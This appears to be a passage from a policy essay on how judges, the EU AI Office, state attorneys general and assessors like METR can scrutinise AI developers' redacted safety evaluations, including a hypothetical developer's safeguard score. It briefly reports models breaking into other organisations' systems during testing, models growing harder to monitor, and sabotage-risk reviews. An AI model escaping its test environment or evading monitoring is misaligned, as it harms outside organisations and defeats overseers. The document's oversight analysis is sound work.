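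The strict test is effective against generic claims of commercial harm. When Apple sued the chip company Rivos over trade secrets, it asked to seal passages about employee pay, the titles of monthly reports and how Apple differed from its competitors. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Sealing Order*, the judge refused because Apple's argument could have applied to almost anything it hadn't published. But he sealed many passages describing the disputed technology.

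That court's local rules also require the party to list each passage it wants to redact and explain what interest it is protecting, what injury disclosure would cause and why a narrower redaction wouldn't be enough. Unlike the reader of an SB 53 redaction notice, a judge can read the redacted passage, so the judge doesn't have to accept a vague justification.

### How judges have treated AI developers' claims

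The New York copyright cases tested whether a developer could choose which evidence was relevant. News publishers first asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, but in October 2025 it proposed instead to search that sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. It argued that 99.99% of the transcripts had nothing to do with the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025).

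Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that even conversations that didn't reproduce the plaintiffs' work could help show whether ChatGPT competes with it. Stein accepted that users had a sincere interest in privacy, but he thought the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and the existing protective order were enough to protect it.

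By analogy, a developer that had tested a safeguard 500 times would struggle to justify handing over only the tests it considered relevant. Without the others, it might be impossible to work out how often the safeguard fails.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge reviewed a developer's redactions one by one. Authors had sued Anthropic over the books it used to train its models. Both sides asked to seal so much that the court denied every pending request, then let them submit narrower ones. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the narrower requests on January 15, 2026. Her *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) recalled the early "epidemic of oversealing" by both sides.

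The judge let Anthropic hide most of the breakdown of its training data by source, but not the total amount, which was out of date and mattered to the case. In several places she let it black out the figures but not the units, so a reader could tell thousands from millions without learning the exact number. She also refused some requests because the information was two years old in a fast-moving industry. That reasoning could help a plaintiff who wants to publish poor test results for a model the developer has since replaced.

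Her rulings on Anthropic's internal research are the most useful guide to how a judge might treat a safety evaluation. In an ablation study, which measures what part of the training data contributes by leaving it out, she let Anthropic redact the graphs and several pages. But she found that other redactions in the study went further than Anthropic had declared, and appeared intended to obscure evidence of whether it had copied the books wilfully. In another research document, she found redactions that hid little except embarrassing or damaging points. But she approved every redaction in a document on evaluations of training data, because they hid specific, commercially useful information that was less important to the case.

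Anthropic made both good and bad claims, and an outsider reading only the redacted versions could not have told them apart. But Martínez-Olguín was weighing each passage's importance to a copyright case, not to public safety. A judge applying the same method could seal an alarming test result that had little to do with the lawsuit.

A more recent case involved dangerous information. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims, their families and the province sued OpenAI in California, and OpenAI tried to keep the killer's ChatGPT conversations sealed. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal most of them, noting that much of the material was already public, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). At the plaintiffs' request, she allowed redactions of practical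 guidance on making explosives and other weapons.

OpenAI had also cited the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley was unpersuaded, partly because no Canadian authority had asked her to seal anything. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the province opposed sealing and that the police knew about the request but took no position. When a developer says it is keeping a secret for someone else's sake, a judge can find out whether that person or agency wants it kept.

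Chat logs don't show what a developer had learned from its own tests. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have ruled directly on whether an AI developer could withhold a safety evaluation. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a family's lawsuit over a teenager's death, the sealing question again concerned chat transcripts. OpenAI (2025) submitted them under seal and said it would follow the court's decision on what to make public. In Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of corporate structure, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce documents about its board's brief firing of Sam Altman (Eslinger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*).

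A court may soon rule on internal safety records. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) reports that the province has named OpenAI's internal review records and the chat logs as the most important evidence in its case. Until there is a ruling, predictions about how courts will treat safety evaluations rest on analogies with training data, chat logs and business plans.

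### Meta's research on teenagers

The nearest precedent on a company's research into its own harms concerns social media. The District of Columbia sued Meta over harm to children, and Meta handed over some documents that it later tried to claw back, claiming they were privileged. According to the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, the District asked Judge Yvonne Williams in August 2025 to review the documents in private (in camera) and find that they were not privileged.

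Williams granted the motion in October. She applied the crime-fraud exception, which denies privilege to lawyer-client communications that further a crime or fraud, and barred Meta from retrieving the documents, according to MLex's *Meta can't use privilege to hide documents, DC judge says* (2025). She said Meta's lawyers had advised employees to amend internal research on harm to teenagers' mental health to reduce the company's legal liability. She didn't decide whether anyone had followed the advice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

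Meta asked Williams to reconsider and lost. It then asked the District's highest court to intervene. The court refused in July 2026 because Meta hadn't shown a "clear and indisputable" right to relief (Varona, 2026, *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*). That standard is hard to meet, so the refusal leaves the order in place without endorsing Williams's reasoning.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that had supported Meta, regards the ruling as an expansion of the crime-fraud exception (*Case Updates*, 2026). Lawyers often tell employees to write carefully, and the *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a published guide on how to avoid creating "the Internal Document from Hell". It is reasonable to worry that employees might stop consulting lawyers about safety research if a company could lose its privilege over ordinary advice of that kind. But telling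 a researcher not to exaggerate is very different from telling her to change a finding because it could lose the company a lawsuit.

Judges sometimes refuse to apply the exception. In a copyright case a month earlier, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) declined to apply it against Meta. The plaintiffs had cited no authority for applying it to a document that Meta created after the alleged crime was over.

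In the federal social media litigation in California, a judge also ordered Meta in September 2026 to review its privilege claims over 300 documents again. Atkins (2026) reports in *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* that the plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the shorthand for attorney-client privilege. The hats are weak evidence about any particular document, but if staff come to treat privilege as a routine label, a reader of the privilege log learns very little from seeing it there.

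### What judges can do that other reviewers can't

A federal judge normally has the job for life, and neither side in a case chooses or pays the judge. METR, by contrast, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that dislikes a judge's ruling can appeal, but it can't decline to work with that judge next time.

Judges can also punish a party that refuses to answer by fining it or treating a disputed fact as proven against it. A litigant who meets the kind of resistance GAO met over DOGE can therefore go back to the judge. In March 2026, Wang found that an OpenAI witness had not prepared properly for a deposition and that his answers and the company's objections had frustrated the questioning. She also ordered OpenAI to produce the journal of its president, Greg Brockman, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important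 ruling on discovery disputes* (2026).

Judges usually give reasons for their rulings as a normal part of the job, though a regulator or an assessor could also publish reasons. Martínez-Olguín's 21-page order explains, often in a sentence or two, why Anthropic could redact one line but not the next. Other developers can learn from it which redactions will survive a challenge.

Litigation gives the opposing party a strong motive to look for what the company missed or concealed. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a court order that released the source code of FST, a program for analysing DNA evidence. An audit then found that FST left out some of the less informative genetic data, which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. This omission wasn't apparent from descriptions of the program's method. An AI developer's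 summary of a safety test could leave out an equally important choice, such as which failed runs the testers excluded.

### Where courts fall short

The most serious weakness of relying on courts is that somebody has to sue first, and better procedure can't do much about that. AI developers have many opponents, and eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits against OpenAI on a single day in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). But people mostly sue over harm that has already happened, and discovery covers only evidence relevant to their claims. A lawsuit over a teenager's death won't normally uncover a test of whether a model can help make a pathogen. If the danger is a future catastrophe, there may be no plaintiff until after it happens.

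Even a plaintiff with a good claim may not know what to ask for. Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in which litigants need evidence to justify requesting evidence. Courts declined to order the release of the source code of TrueAllele, another DNA program, in 21 of the 24 proceedings where they considered it. In one of the exceptions, the defendant could point to the flaw that the court-ordered audit had found in FST. SB 53 may help future plaintiffs because they can learn from a redaction notice that a test exists, and the five-year retention rule means that the developer should still have it.

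Most judges also lack the technical knowledge to assess an AI evaluation on their own, and may rely on the developer's account. In a Californian case about TrueAllele, the court relied largely on evidence from the program's developer, who had a financial interest in it. A New Jersey court was more sceptical, and noted that the developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting the program. A judge reading a biological test result could struggle to tell a dangerous detail from one found in any textbook.

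Federal judges can appoint their own experts, and usually make the parties pay. This helps only if the judge can find someone who understands frontier models and has no tie to the company or its rivals. Cen and colleagues warn that independent experts are becoming scarce. They suggest courts could sometimes substitute one kind of access for another. For example, a plaintiff who can't inspect a model's internal workings might learn enough by querying it and reading its logs. A judge could apply the same idea to a withheld safeguard test by letting the plaintiff's experts repeat it.

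When a judge reviews a document in camera, the lawyers who want it can't argue about its contents because they haven't read it. The judge hears a detailed explanation from the company and mostly guesses from its opponent. For trade secrets and dangerous results, courts usually solve this by letting the opponent's outside lawyers and vetted experts read the document under a protective order. That doesn't work for legal advice, because privilege protects it from those readers. A special master with no stake in the outcome can at least test the company's explanation.

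Special masters also help review large volumes of documents, though slowly. In October 2026, Meta agreed to have one review potentially thousands of its privilege claims. The judge had refused to let the company use an AI tool to recheck the 170,000 documents at issue, according to *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master* (Atkins, 2026). At five minutes per document, reading them all would take one person more than 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. A single safety report would take far less time to review, but an important test result could be one entry among thousands in a log that nobody has time to check.

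Sometimes neither side wants disclosure. In *Bartz*, both sides asked to seal too much. Judges must apply the sealing test even when the parties agree, and outsiders can ask to intervene, as the Center for Auto Safety did in the Chrysler case. But a busy judge is less likely to catch an unjustified request to seal when no one objects.

Settlements can end the scrutiny. In August 2026 a federal judge let state attorneys general show jurors some of Meta's internal documents in their opening statements, weeks before witnesses would have introduced most of that evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026). Meta settled with the states the same month, so some of the documents may never have come out in testimony. Cen and colleagues note that companies have often settled after a court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws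 in their systems. A settlement may be good for the plaintiff, but it lets a developer pay to end disclosure just as the evidence becomes most interesting.

Judges differ on how a settlement should affect the sealing of records already filed with the court. In Apple's dispute with Rivos, the judge held that he had to decide the sealing requests whether or not the case settled, and applied the strict test to documents filed with a motion he might never rule on. In *Bartz*, Judge Martínez-Olguín unsealed a good deal despite the settlement, but she granted the remaining sealing requests connected with discovery disputes and said she would reconsider them if the settlement collapsed.

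### The six passages in a lawsuit

Suppose survivors of a bombing sue the invented developer, claiming that its filter should have blocked the bomber's requests, and ask for the full safety evaluation. The table gives the most likely answers to the two questions, assuming the case is in California and the strict sealing test applies to anything the parties file.

| Withheld passage | Would the survivors' lawyers see it? | Would the public see it if a party filed it? |
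|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biological result | Probably not, because the attack didn't involve a pathogen | No |
| Training method | Probably not, because it has little to do with the filter | No |
| Poor score on a safeguard test | Yes | Probably, perhaps without details of the requests it missed |
| Share of internal use monitored | Probably not, because it concerns the developer's own staff | Uncertain |
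| Lawyer's memo | No, unless the privilege claim fails | No, unless the privilege claim fails |
| Customer's name | Only if the incident resembles the attack | Probably not |

Court review would make the biggest difference for the safeguard score. The survivors need the score to show that the developer knew its filter missed 31 of 100 dangerous requests. The developer could tell the judge that publishing it would help attackers, but it would have to explain how, and the judge could ask whether the developer still uses that filter. A judge who followed Corley's approach might redact the requests and release the score.

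The memo would appear in the privilege log. If it only discussed liability, the survivors would have little reason to challenge the claim of privilege. A challenge would be more likely to succeed if other evidence suggested that the lawyer had told engineers to change the score before publication. The survivors could then ask the judge to read the memo privately and cite Williams's ruling, although a judge in California wouldn't have to follow it.

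The developer monitors only 40% of what its staff do with the model, and that figure would probably stay secret. It has no obvious connection with a bombing by an outside user, so the judge might never read the passage that contains it or decide whether the developer was right to withhold it. The survivors' lawyers could win their case without learning the figure.

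## The case for review by a regulator

A regulator with the right powers would not have to wait for a bombing or a lawsuit to ask the invented developer how much of its internal use it monitors, and it could act on the answer without publishing it. The European Union has given its regulator such powers over the most capable AI models, and the regulator first used them in August 2026. California collects much less information. The US federal government reviews some models before release under a voluntary framework that it has refused to make public, which illustrates the main objection to relying on regulators.

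### How an agency reads a secret without publishing it

A company that submits a confidential document to an agency commonly provides both the full text and a public version. It marks the passages in the full text that it wants to keep from the public, removes them from the public version, and gives its reasons. Officials can then compare each reason with the passage. If they doubt a reason, they can ask the company to explain, and some agencies can order it to release the passage. The officials and any outside experts they hire must keep the withheld passages confidential.

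*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the EU's version of this approach, in which more sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under a duty of confidentiality. Authorities receive a model's technical documentation, businesses that build products on the model receive the information they need to do so, and the public receives a summary of the training data.

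An agency can also act on a withheld evaluation without publishing it. If officials learn that a filter misses 31 of 100 dangerous requests, they can tell the developer to fix it, and customers are safer even if they never see the number. If the result were only published, the developer would decide whether to fix the filter, under whatever pressure its customers and critics could apply.

### What the EU can demand

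The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that the act requires developers to draw up, and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply, according to the text in RGPD's *Article 91*. For the most capable models, which the act calls models with systemic risk, this documentation includes safety evaluations. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a violation first, whereas California's Attorney General would need some reason to investigate a redaction.

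If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92. It can also test it to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* sets out. The AI Office must first consult a board of member state representatives, but it doesn't need the developer's agreement.

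Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, the European Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it, along with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't see which tests officials run and prepare the model for them next time.

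The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with any AI provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. It must also check their security arrangements. The developer can object that an expert isn't independent or qualified, but the Commission decides.

Article 78 requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps apply the act, to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including source code. It also protects investigations and public and national security, so the duty can cover a dangerous test result with no commercial value. The article makes an exception for the situations listed in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

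A duty of secrecy protects genuine secrets, but it doesn't tell officials which claims are genuine. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies can impede the act's transparency rules by claiming that basic features of their systems are proprietary. The Commission's new regulation has a procedure for testing such claims once it has opened proceedings that could end in a fine:

1. The Commission can require the developer to identify what it considers confidential, justify the claim for each document or part of one, and supply a redacted version with a short description of each redaction.
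2. If the developer doesn't do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.
3. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds that an overriding interest favors disclosure, it tells the developer and allows one week for objections.
4. If the developer objects, the Commission may issue a decision with reasons and a disclosure date at least one week later.

In theory, a developer could lose a confidentiality claim about two weeks after the Commission rejected it, though the developer could then go to the EU's courts. In the fertiliser case, Simplot needed three months just to get its documents before the judge.

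But the procedure applies only after the Commission opens proceedings, and its main purpose is to let an accused company see the evidence against it while protecting other people's secrets. The EU has given its regulator strong powers to read withheld evaluations, but nothing in the regulation requires officials to compare every developer's public safety report with the full one.

### The Code of Practice

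Developers also give regulators documents without a specific request. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to give the AI Office its full framework for managing severe risks. By the time it puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must normally also supply a report on the model's risks, the evaluations used to assess them and the safeguards. It may redact this report only where national security law requires it to. The public gets at most a summary, which can leave out commercially sensitive details.

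The AI Office should therefore already have the safeguard score when it reads the developer's public claims about the filter, whereas no official in California automatically receives the score.

Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer can comply with the act in another way. The AI Office also depends on what the developer chose to test and how honestly it reported the results. In an open letter, three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained that the act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about evaluation results and computing power, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

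### The first information requests

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. In one set, the Commission asked about safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

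Mondaq's article describes the requests to developers of general-purpose models as legally binding, although they were titled "Simple request for information". Companies can ignore simple requests about some AI systems under a different part of the act. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a binding request or gives a misleading answer up to €15 million or 3% of its global annual turnover. The higher figure applies, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

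The Commission then sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, after both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the questions went out on November 6, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates them to October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk notes that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

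The companies had filed incident reports as the act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A regulator is better placed than a plaintiff because it can keep asking questions, but it still has to know there is something to ask about.

Both companies replied on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It can't use its procedure for rejecting confidentiality claims until it opens proceedings, so there is no evidence yet of how strictly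 it will judge those claims.

The Commission may also face a dispute over jurisdiction. The AI Act exempts some research activities, and the incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources argued the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, while lawyers contest the act's reach. If the exemption is broad, the Commission could struggle to demand results from tests that never led to a product, which may include some of the most worrying results.

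### California's confidential summaries

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the regular summaries of internal-use risk that SB 53 requires, but it has no express power to demand the assessments behind them.

Only staff who need to know may read the internal-use summaries. According to the law firm Goodwin, the office or the Attorney General may share reports of critical safety incidents with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Goodwin describes no similar route for sharing the summaries.

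Goodwin also reads SB 53 as letting developers redact the summaries before sending them. That reading may be wrong, because the act's redaction rule covers documents that developers publish. If it is right, the developer decides both what to summarise and what to redact, even when the only readers are a few officials who can't share the result with the public. The summaries could still alert the office to a growing danger, but an official who suspected that a summary was misleading would have little to compare it with.

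### Hattingh's proposal

Hattingh would give states a procedure for checking redactions in the safety documents that developers already have to publish. It has four steps:

1. The developer sends its redactions to the state's attorney general with a justification for each.
2. The attorney general evaluates them against a legal standard.
3. If the attorney general wants to contest a trade-secret claim, the developer gets a hearing, where it can also suggest another way to give the public enough information.
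4. The developer releases a revised public document.

The third step lets the attorney general accept a compromise between the original redaction and the full text. For example, a developer that refused to publish its method for testing a filter might agree to publish the failure rate and a general description of the test.

The procedure needs a standard, and Hattingh's would include the public-interest exception that California and New York left out. A developer could not rely on trade secrecy to redact information the public needs to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. It could still redact that information on other grounds, such as public safety. Legislators could also list information that always stays secret, such as model weights, or that developers must always disclose.

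Rules in other fields limit trade secrecy for health and safety information. Hattingh cites a California law that exempts certain health and safety data from trade secrecy, and a Pennsylvania rule on storage tanks that can require disclosure of health and safety information even when it is a trade secret. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals make companies defend their secrecy claims when the government challenges them, and members of the public can petition for a challenge.

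Hattingh doesn't settle who should bear the burden of proof. If the developer bears it, a vague justification fails, as xAI's did in court. If the state bears it, officials have to show that a passage isn't commercially valuable, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Putting the burden on the developer seems better for test results, but putting it on the state has some appeal for training methods, where a mistaken order to publish could destroy a valuable secret. A state could assign the burden differently for each.

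He also leaves open whether the attorney general must review every redaction or may choose which to review, and whether an independent administrative body should do the work instead. Mandatory review may need few staff, because there are few frontier developers. If ten of them each published four documents a year, with 15 redactions in each document, there would be 600 redactions. At two hours each, one full-time official could review them all in well under a year, not counting hearings. Optional review would cost less and can still deter overclaiming if officials choose redactions at random. If a developer made ten improper redactions, an office that checked a random tenth of all redactions would have about a 65% chance of reading at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If officials reviewed only the redactions that someone complained about, they would again depend on employees to come forward.

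### Why a regulator may be the best reader

A regulator can hire specialists and keep them, whereas a judge sees one company's documents because somebody sued it and may never see another AI evaluation. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, as Mätzler notes, and the Commission is building secure environments where it can examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Officials who have read 20 biological evaluations should be much better than a judge at telling a dangerous detail from one found in a textbook.

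A regulator can also compare developers. Each developer has to guess what its rivals do, which weakens the best argument for self-classification, that the developer knows which of its methods are really secret. An agency that reads every developer's full report may find that three of them independently use the "secret" test that a fourth has redacted. It would then know more than the fourth developer about the value of that secret. The agency could at least question the redaction more closely, though it might struggle to explain its decision, because telling the fourth developer that others use the same test would reveal something about them.

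A regulator can compare safety practices across developers. A developer that monitors 40% of its internal AI use may think that is normal. If every other developer monitors more than 90%, the regulator can see that something is wrong without knowing in advance what the right share is. Judges rarely have the other companies' figures, and readers of redacted reports never do.

A regulator can read an evaluation before anyone is hurt. This matters most for the dangers least likely to reach a court in time, such as a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and in extreme cases can restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. The AI Office has also opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from businesses that build on the models, either of which can prompt a review.

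### Moving the secret from the company to the government

One objection is that a regulator's review may leave the public no better informed. A few officials learn the safeguard score that only the developer knew before, and the public has to trust both the officials and the developer. If the officials are slow, timid or too close to the industry, nobody outside can tell.

The American framework for testing frontier models gives this objection some force. In early August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing certain advanced models before release. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for the non-profit Protect Democracy, reports that the administration described the framework only in general terms and didn't disclose its legal basis or which companies were taking part. Protect Democracy had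 requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records. *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026) reports that the group sued four federal bodies on September 1, complaining of a "secret de facto regulatory regime".

The White House argued that parts of the evaluations could involve classified information. Its spokesperson added that the White House would not broadcast even unclassified material to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

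In a letter and index dated October 30, the government said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and was withholding every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (November 2026). One record is the seven-page framework. Another is a seven-page draft executive order, which the government identified as the record on its legal authority. The other 28 are mostly emails telling AI developers which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release.

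The government cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential commercial information, and the privilege for internal deliberations and legal advice. It said disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

These records are not safety evaluations, so the case is weak evidence of how officials would treat one. The secrecy here is worse in one respect, because the government is withholding the rules of the review. The public can accept not seeing a pathogen protocol, but it can hardly judge a reviewer without knowing what the reviewer checks. The EU published its rules on access, experts and confidentiality in its official journal, so a government can keep companies' secrets without hiding its own procedures.

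By suing, Protect Democracy obtained an index that describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it, and a judge can now examine those reasons. Nobody could have used FOIA to get the same from a private developer. Giving a document to the government can therefore create a new way to challenge its secrecy, but the Supreme Court has made that challenge much harder to win for commercial information.

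### Confidential business information after *Argus Leader*

FOIA's Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that they obtained from someone else. For decades, many courts held that information a company had to supply was confidential only if its release would probably cause "substantial competitive harm" or make it harder for the government to collect such information in future. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm test.

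The *Argus Leader*, a newspaper in South Dakota, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received from food stamps. The Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It didn't decide whether that assurance is always necessary. Three justices would have kept a requirement to show that disclosure would cause genuine harm.

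A federal agency that received the hypothetical developer's evaluation in confidence could probably withhold the safeguard score under this rule, if a court accepted that the score is commercial information. The developer wouldn't have to show that a competitor could gain from seeing it. A separate provision of FOIA still requires the agency to foresee some harm to an interest the exemption protects, and courts disagree about what that means for business information. Even so, the public could well find the score harder to get from an agency than from a court file, because a judge in California would demand compelling reasons to seal it.

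FOIA governs only federal records, so it wouldn't determine what a state attorney general could release under Hattingh's proposal. Congress could also require a federal agency to publish safety information that Exemption 4 would otherwise let it withhold. The objection is therefore a stronger reason to specify what regulators must publish, in the law that gives them access to the full text, than to deny them that access.

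### Testing that depends on permission

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has had the expertise to test advanced models but not the legal power, so it tests them by arrangement with their developers. In spring 2026 its position looked better than the European Commission's. AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos, while the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's enforcement powers didn't yet apply.

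By September AISI's access had become less reliable. Anthropic left AISI out of its pre-release testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1, which it released on September 1. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share the models they launched on September 22 with AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites Politico for this request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

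AISI kept some access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to any organisation outside the United States. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported fears in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models.

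An expert public body whose access to a new model depends on consent can evidently lose that access within weeks, and it may need consent from more than the developer. Legal powers should help, because a company that wants to sell in Europe has to take the Commission's demands seriously, but they may not be enough if the company's own government objects. Bloomberg notes that formal EU proceedings could raise tensions with the Trump administration. So far, the Commission has publicly confirmed obtaining written answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not tests of their models.

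### The six passages before a regulator

The table gives the most likely outcomes if the hypothetical developer sells its model in the EU, has signed the Code of Practice, and publishes its evaluation in a state that has adopted Hattingh's procedure and his public-interest exception.

| Withheld passage | Could the EU's AI Office read it? | Could Hattingh's procedure make it public? |
|---|---|---|
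| Hazardous biological result | Yes | No, because the danger ground would still apply |
| Training method | Yes, if it needs the method to assess compliance | Probably not, because the public can understand the risk without it |
| Poor score on a safeguard test | Yes | Probably, if the danger claim fails |
| Share of internal use monitored | Probably, unless the research exemption applies | Perhaps in general terms |
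| Lawyer's memo | Probably not | No |
| Customer's name | Only if it needs to investigate the incident | No |

The memo has less legal protection in Europe than an American lawyer might expect. In competition cases, EU courts don't extend privilege to advice from in-house lawyers. If they applied the same rule under the AI Act, the Commission might be able to demand a memo written by the developer's in-house lawyer, but it would still have to explain why it needed that legal advice to assess the model.

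A regulator would add most by checking what share of internal use the developer monitors. A court hearing the bombing case might never see the 40% figure, but the AI Office could ask for it, compare it with other developers' figures and press for more monitoring, without revealing anything to an intruder. Publishing the figure is harder to justify while the gap in monitoring remains. Hattingh's procedure might produce a statement that the developer monitors "some but not most" internal use, which is vaguer than 40% but far more honest than "we monitor internal use".

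Hattingh's exception would defeat the trade-secret claim over the safeguard score, because the public can't judge the filter without knowing how often it fails. The developer would then rely on its other argument, that publishing the score would help attackers. The hearing he describes covers trade-secret claims, so a state would have to extend it to claims of danger, or developers would learn to cite danger instead. With that change, the attorney general could ask whether the filter was still in use, and could let the developer replace it before publishing the score.

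## The case for review by a trusted third party

A developer can show its withheld results to an outside assessor without a lawsuit or law forcing it to, and the assessor can then publish its opinion of them. METR has reviewed confidential material from Anthropic and OpenAI several times and usually publishes the main terms it worked under. Those terms have varied a lot, and readers need to know them to judge how much to trust METR's conclusions.

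### Two reviews of Anthropic's redactions

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the full draft and a version with Anthropic's proposed redactions. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and on whether the redactions were appropriate, without revealing anything confidential.

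According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic removed relatively little from the public version: technical details of how it filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the status of some internal research. Anthropic cited misuse risk and commercial sensitivity, and METR agreed that the redacted material fitted those reasons. METR also confirmed that every redaction was marked in the text. Readers of the public version couldn't have checked this themselves, because an unmarked cut looks like ordinary text.

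METR considered only one group of redactions material to its assessment. These covered how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between its Claude models, and included an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Claude Opus 4. METR agreed that the details should stay secret but recommended that Anthropic summarise them, and the final report described the kind of evidence METR had seen. Hattingh's proposed hearing is meant to produce this sort of compromise, but METR and Anthropic reached theirs by correspondence.

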